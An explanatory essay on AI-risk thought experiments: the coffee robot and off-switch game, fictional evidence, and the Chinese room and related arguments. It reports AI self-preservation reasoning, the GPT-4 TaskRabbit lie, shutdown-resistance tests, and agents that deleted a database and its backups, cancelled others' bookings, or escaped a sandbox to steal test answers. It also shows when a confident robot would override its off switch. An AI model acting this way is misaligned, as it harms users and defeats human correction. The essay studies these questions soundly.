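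Russell defended the argument in a 2019 public exchange with other researchers, later reproduced online as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a simple mathematical model in which the robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human has some chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small that chance is, the best plan includes pressing the button. Russell considered this a mathematical observation that nobody could dispute.

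The neuroscientist Tony Zador disputed whether the example described anything real. He argued that killing people is risky for a robot that is not omnipotent, because they may retaliate, and that an omnipotent robot could protect its switch in countless other ways. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, and compared this to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Each was right under his own assumptions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off. If the robot can press a button that disables the human without risk, pressing it raises the chance of coffee from 99% to 100%. If pressing it brings a 5% chance that other people stop the robot, the chance of coffee falls to 95%, and the robot leaves the human alone. The model therefore shows that a robot can protect itself without a survival instinct, but how far it would go depends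 on the risk of resisting, which the model sets at zero.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, also objected that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He argued that a second machine, built only to stop dangerous machines, would beat a general-purpose one with similar computing power. His main objection was that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligence with an open-ended objective and no safeguards. He compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to leave out the brakes.

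In the same exchange, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that it had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective. Capable engineers had therefore put a wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. But the example also supports LeCun's point, which was that a company had noticed a problem and fixed it. Facebook's system could not stop its engineers from changing its objective. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk with humanity's survival.

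### The off-switch game

Russell's proposed solution is a robot that wants only what people want but is unsure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, tested the idea with a game for one human and one robot. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

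Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Its options have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Letting a well-informed human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human will allow the action only if it is good. The off switch is valuable to this robot because the human's decision gives it information. If the switch instead turned the robot off at random half of the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with any doubt about whether its action is good has a positive incentive to leave the switch working, if the human always chooses correctly.

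The robot's incentive to let the human switch it off disappears when the robot has no doubt and the human is fallible. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10 and the human wrongly switches it off 10% of the time, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so even a robot whose only goal is to help overrides the human.

Between these extremes, if a good action gains as much as a bad one loses and the human errs equally often either way, the robot should wait only when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot with 60% confidence waits for anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, while one with 95% confidence waits only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time. The robot's deference therefore depends on how reliable it thinks its own judgment and the human's are, so a wrongly confident robot will be hard to correct.

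People would sometimes want a robot to override an attempt to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For the same reason, Russell rejects a fixed rule that a robot must always obey anyone who tries to switch it off. Making the robot extremely unsure of everything would not solve the problem either, because it would then be of little use.

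The result also assumes that the robot's only aim is the human's benefit, that the human's choices reflect what is good for the human, that the game has a single round, and that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it wanted to know, and then decide for itself. To model human error, the original paper assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do without them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to cases where the players do not see everything. These cases matter because a superintelligence would probably know much that its supervisors did not, and it might reasonably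 expect them to make mistakes.

Developers would also have to solve the engineering problem of training a machine to have this aim and this kind of doubt, since the mathematics only describes how such a machine would behave. LeCun's safeguards present the same difficulty.

### People sent for coffee

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that intelligent beings don't behave like the robot. She told Amanda Gefter for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) that a person sent for coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them. She thinks the argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works.

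The reply to Mitchell's example, as with the paperclip maximizer, is that people also care about other things, while Russell's robot has no goal except fetching coffee. The example is a good reason not to infer the robot's behaviour from its intelligence alone, but it does not refute a model of a machine with a single goal.

Mitchell herself mentions a possible example of single-mindedness, the large corporation. She cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who argued that large corporations pursue one goal at any cost and that people model their fears of AI on them. Russell also uses corporations as examples, including fossil fuel companies that maximize profit. If Chiang is right, organizations of ordinary people can behave somewhat like the coffee robot when their incentives are narrow enough.

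### Fictional evidence

Another objection is that these stories influence people in a way they shouldn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of the paperclip maximizer, raised this objection to science fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he brought up advanced AI, people often replied by mentioning *The Terminator*. They treated the film as a historical case, as if its events had happened on another planet, though they did not believe it was a prophecy. A story treated as an observation in this way is fictional evidence.

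Yudkowsky's main reason is that a storyteller cannot express uncertainty. A forecaster can give a weapon a 30% chance of being a sword and a 20% chance of being a crowbar, but a novelist has to choose one. Each choice makes the scene more vivid and the whole sequence of events less likely. A story also determines which possibilities people consider. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will resemble *The Matrix* has already singled out one very detailed possibility without any evidence for it.

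Russell uses the Midas story to illustrate a claim about optimizers, not as fictional evidence that machines will ruin people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove their version of the claim without mentioning Midas, so a critic has to attack the proof's assumptions. The argument view recommends treating any thought experiment this way. Yudkowsky's warning about attention still applies, because the story makes people think about badly worded requests. Someone who has heard only that story may never consider a machine that understood the request and wanted something else.

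Gefter's essay extends the complaint to stories about real systems. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often described how GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, hired a person through the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be visually impaired. Both Harari and the account OpenAI published left out what the testers had done. According to Gefter, transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, show that the testers instructed GPT-4 to hire a human, told it that it had a TaskRabbit account, and gave it a false name and a credit card. They also prompted it when it lost track of the task. Quanta later corrected Gefter's description of how the humans had guided the model.

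Given the missing details, the test is not evidence that GPT-4 came up with the plan, though the model did invent the excuse about its eyesight. Gefter attributes the excuse to GPT-4's training, since the internet is full of accounts of visually impaired people struggling with these puzzles. That may explain the lie, but the worker still believed it.

Models have also resisted shutdown in some tests, but a test that instructs a model to put its goal above everything else shows little about what the model would do without that instruction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, had cited such a result in a lecture as a sign that AI systems want to survive. When Gefter asked whether Anthropic's model Claude had a survival instinct, Hinton answered with the coffee argument: any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realize that it must survive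 to achieve the goals people gave it. This argument does not depend on the test result, so it cannot make the result stronger evidence. But the instructions matter less to safety than Gefter suggests, because users also give AI systems goals, and some will word them recklessly. Mitchell, who regards much of this behaviour as role-playing, says that a role-playing system with access to someone's bank account could still do catastrophic damage.

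### A third anchor

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defends imagined cases on different grounds in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022). He observes that AI systems often acquire abilities that nobody designed, simply because developers make them larger, so current systems are an unreliable guide to future ones. He proposes thought experiments as a third source of predictions, alongside current systems and human behavior.

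The participants often misunderstand each other partly because Mitchell reasons from people, Gefter from current models and Russell from an ideal optimizer. Each starting point has a known weakness. People have desires that evolution gave them, current models will soon be out of date, and nobody has built an ideal optimizer. If future systems are likely to surprise people, there is good reason to consult thought experiments, but not to trust any particular one.

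### Genies at work

AI agents, which carry out tasks for people by acting on computer systems, now provide real cases to compare with the stories. Schneier and Raghavan describe three from 2026. One agent ran into trouble during a routine job and deleted a company's database and all the backups. Another got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. In the third case, which is the closest to gaming a score, an unreleased OpenAI model that was supposed to take a hacking test in an isolated environment got out onto the internet and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers.

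These cases support the Midas story better than the coffee story. In each, the agent ignored something its users cared about but had not spelled out or had not enforced well enough. The OpenAI model also got past a barrier to its goal, as the coffee robot would, but Schneier and Raghavan do not describe any of the three agents as trying to avoid being switched off. The failures are also relevant to Barnett's argument about GPT-4's grasp of human values, because a model that could explain why cancelling strangers' bookings is wrong may still cancel them while working on a task.

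Three incidents cannot show how often this happens, because people don't report the gym bookings that go smoothly. Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what the person meant. Such a test is hard to design. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) evaluates agents on what users leave unsaid, and uses an AI system to write the test scenarios. When an agent passes one, the system is told to change it slightly so that the agent fails next time, for example by adding a constraint that the agent can discover only by looking around first. This is a good way to find an agent's weaknesses, but the failure rate on scenarios chosen for their difficulty would be a poor estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

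## The Chinese room and the claim that a machine without desires is harmless

The paperclip maximizer and the coffee robot are dangerous because of the goals they pursue. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) held that no computer has goals of its own, and in 2014 he concluded that superintelligent machines rising up by themselves were "not a real danger". He based this on the Chinese room, his 1980 thought experiment.

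### The story and its premises

Searle's original target was a program that Roger Schank's team had built at Yale to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he did not, although the story doesn't include that detail. Some researchers said that such programs literally understood the stories, a view Searle called strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

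Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies them only by their shapes. He does not know that people outside are sending him a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually the answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, and those answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English ones.

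The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes Searle's argument this way. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle offered a more general argument, for which the room supplies the third premise:

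1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they manipulate symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Form by itself is not enough for meaning.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind. Searle still held that machines can think, because brains are machines and they think. He allowed that Martians made of different stuff, or an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain, might think too.

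### Changing the room

The best-known replies to Searle's story work like Dennett's test of turning the knobs.

Many critics grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they compare him to the processor in a computer. They think the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, does understand it. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorizes everything, works outdoors, and does all the steps in his head. The man is now the whole system, and he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

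That response is less decisive than it looks. David Cole suggested asking the room in Chinese how tall it is, or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast, because they would come from the program. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his report that he understands nothing is not evidence about that other mind, even if both are in one head. Searle objected that the only reason critics had to believe in a second mind was the quality of the answers, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding was the point in dispute. He was right that Cole's questions do not prove that a second mind exists. But strong AI requires only that running the program creates understanding, and the man's ignorance does not refute that.

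Another version puts the room inside a robot, with cameras for eyes and motors for limbs. Searle replied that this would only give the man more symbols. He wouldn't know that some of them came from a camera, or that some of those he handed back moved the robot's legs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of connection between the word "hamburger" and a hamburger, but argued that this doesn't show every connection would be wrong.

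Suppose instead that the rules copy every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In Searle's version of this case, the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes arranged like the brain's connections, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood. But this verdict rests on a feeling that waterworks don't understand things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it no longer rests on what Searle would notice from inside.

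The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the brain case harder for Searle by imagining surgeons who replace a person's brain cells, a few at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. The person goes on talking as before, but on Searle's view must eventually stop meaning anything by the words. It is hard to say when that would happen, or how anyone, including the patient, would find out.

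### Speed and size

Searle's man keeps up with a conversation. A real person running a modern language model by hand could not. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs about 2 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations to produce one token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so at one operation per second, without sleep, each token would take

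2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 6,300 years.

A reply of fifty tokens would take more than 300,000 years. To memorize the rules, the man would have to read the parameters at least once, which would take about 3,200 years at one per second. SelfAwarePatterns' *The problems with the Chinese room argument* (2019) makes a similar calculation and considers giving the man higher-level instructions, which might cut the number of steps by a factor of 100. Each token would still take 63 years, and the man would be doing more of the thinking himself.

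If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work equally, they could produce a token every 25 seconds. The writer Anatoly Mickevich imagined something similar in a 1961 story about 1,400 students who spend four hours in a stadium passing binary numbers to one another. The next day they learn they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

Philosophers disagree about whether speed matters. Dennett thought speed was essential to intelligence, because a creature that works out what to do too late is not intelligent in any practical sense. Tim Maudlin replied that slowness does not rule out thought, and this seems true of understanding. The existence of aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than people do would not show that people fail to understand their own languages.

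The room's slowness can still mislead the person judging the case. Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does make such waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be seen. The analogy shows why failing to see understanding in a drastically slowed process is poor evidence that it isn't there, though it does not show that the room understands Chinese.

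Readers also tend to picture too small a system. In 1982 Dennett and Searle quarrelled in *The New York Review of Books* over a misquotation that had turned Searle's "bits of paper" into "a few slips of paper". Dennett couldn't see how the difference mattered, but readers who picture a few slips are picturing something like a phrase book, and the rule book would have to be much more than that. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker can ask the room to add any two numbers. No finite list contains all the answers, so the book must include a method for working them out.

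In every version, the man does not understand Chinese, and hardly anyone disputes that. The further judgment that nothing else in the room understands it either seems to come from watching the mechanism up close. Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another. A visitor to an enlarged brain would likewise see only cells releasing chemicals, yet brains do understand, so the intuition that nothing in the room understands is a poor guide.

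Searle could give up the feeling and rely on his premise that form is not enough for meaning. David Chalmers parodied the resulting argument: recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. But carrying out a recipe is a physical process, and so is running a program. Searle can reply that a cake also needs the right ingredients, while the same program can run on silicon or on water pipes. His argument therefore depends on whether understanding requires particular materials, as crumbliness does, or only parts that work together in the right way, as addition does. The Chinese room cannot settle this, because people's verdicts on it depend on which view they already hold.

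### The octopus

Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect, so no improvement in AI could prove him wrong. The argument by the linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller is more open to being proved wrong this way. Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), describes two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and poses as B.

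The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in response to similar messages. A may be satisfied, since she supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus does not understand her and cannot help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns things outside language. They conclude that the octopus could not learn this relation from any number of messages, because it sees only the expressions. They compare the octopus to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

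They also tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One suggestion it gave was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. When they asked it five times to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave the wrong number four times and no number once. They argued that this sum was beyond any model trained only to predict text.

The prediction about arithmetic was wrong. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) cites the success of language models at adding whole numbers, including work from 2023 on teaching arithmetic to small models. Guerzhoy suggests that the octopus could look for the simplest theory of the world above the sea that explains the messages, much as astronomers worked out the motions of planets they could not touch. Bender and Koller had objected that the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and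 replies to keep up the pretence. Addition shows why it might not need to, since one short method covers infinitely many sums.

Today's chatbots can also give sensible advice about bears and coconut catapults, but they are a less clean test of Bender and Koller's claim about learning from text alone. Developers train many of them on images as well as text, and reward them for correct answers. Bender and Koller had explicitly exempted systems that learn from photos paired with text, or from computer code paired with its expected results, so their claim may be compatible with some of these successes. However, the octopus was a poor guide to what AI systems would be able to do, because developers either added the kinds of training it lacked or succeeded without them. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review studies in which models solve tasks that people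 once thought required humanlike cognition, along with failures that show how differently models and people think.

The claim about meaning is harder to test. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts that the claim follows if meaning is defined as a relation between language and something outside it, but notes that researchers also use other definitions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have no literal meaning because the model lacks the right kind of intentions. They add that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from those words. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks resembling invented languages to present evidence that models form abstractions by way of meaning. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided.

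Bender and Koller wrote that if a system learned to translate accurately without ever seeing a sentence paired with its translation, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and they would perhaps have to say that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone could say the same about every task a machine masters. Nothing a machine did could then refute the claim about meaning, but the claim would no longer imply anything about what machines can do, including how much harm they can cause.

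### No desires, no danger?

Searle made his argument about risk in an October 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. He reasoned that computers are not conscious, that nothing can have real beliefs, desires or motives without consciousness, and that superintelligent computers will therefore not set out on their own to destroy humanity. He accepted that people could program robots to kill, and that a computer doesn't need to be conscious to fly a plane. But he argued that a malicious superintelligence would need real malice, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real".

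The first step goes beyond Searle's 1980 thought experiment, which was about understanding. Searle later treated understanding and consciousness as closely linked, but many philosophers do not.

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström grants Searle the Chinese room argument but disputes the conclusion that a machine without desires is harmless. Searle had admitted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström calls whatever functions as a desire in such a computer a "z-desire" (z for zombie). A human can desire to wipe out humanity, so the computer can form the corresponding z-desire and act on it.

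His more ordinary example is a chess program that rates positions with a formula and tunes the formula by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to give high ratings to certain positions with both its rooks on the c-file, a column of the board. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Knowing that it has only a z-desire to do this doesn't help its opponents. Häggström asks why a paperclip maximizer could not form a z-desire to get rid of people in the same way. The chess example shows that a machine can acquire an aim nobody gave it and pursue it effectively, whether or not it really wants anything. It doesn't show that a paperclip maximizer could succeed in getting rid of people, since the world is much harder to master than a chessboard.

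Russell had already written that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", which can be disastrous when the objective is wrong. Rob Bensinger develops the point in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. Searle had argued that Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of doing so. Bensinger imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush them. That person would care how good Deep Blue was at winning, not whether it met a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

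Bensinger also gives the real example of the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million. The software had neither malice nor a far-reaching plan, so the case supports only the claim that harm does not require a motive. Bostrom had said in a note to the book that whether a machine has "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something) seemed irrelevant to his concerns. Searle's review does not mention this.

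Even if the room argument is sound, Searle's last step fails. "Motive" can mean a conscious desire or whatever steers behaviour towards a result, and the danger depends on the second, which the room argument doesn't address. Bostrom's argument doesn't require a computer to hate anyone, so it would stand even if Searle claimed only that no computer ever will. Searle could also claim that an unconscious machine would plan too badly to be a threat. MIRI concedes that nobody can rule this out, but it is hard for Searle in particular to hold, because his story assumes that a system without understanding can answer questions as well as a person who has it, presumably including questions about strategy.

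Searle also wrote in the review that if a machine's inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replies that this is backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle was discussing what it would take to build an artificial brain. His remark makes sense for that purpose, but it doesn't help in judging whether a machine is safe.

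### Whether anyone is there

Consciousness does matter to the moral status of AI systems, meaning whether people owe them anything for their own sake. A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. An angry zombie with a knife would be as dangerous as an angry person with a knife, but it could not feel pain. Bensinger similarly says that people can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, but that the answer affects how they ought to treat it.

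Searle's argument, if correct, means that developers cannot create a being that can suffer just by writing a program, however convincing its output. If he is wrong, they might create one without realizing it. The systems' statements about themselves are little help in deciding. In 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words, and then, when asked about Searle's argument, that it lacked genuine comprehension. It had been trained on text by people on both sides of the debate, so it could have produced either answer whether or not it understood anything. Settling whether a program understands Chinese would also not settle whether it can suffer, because a dog can suffer without understanding Chinese, and a program might understand Chinese without being able to suffer.
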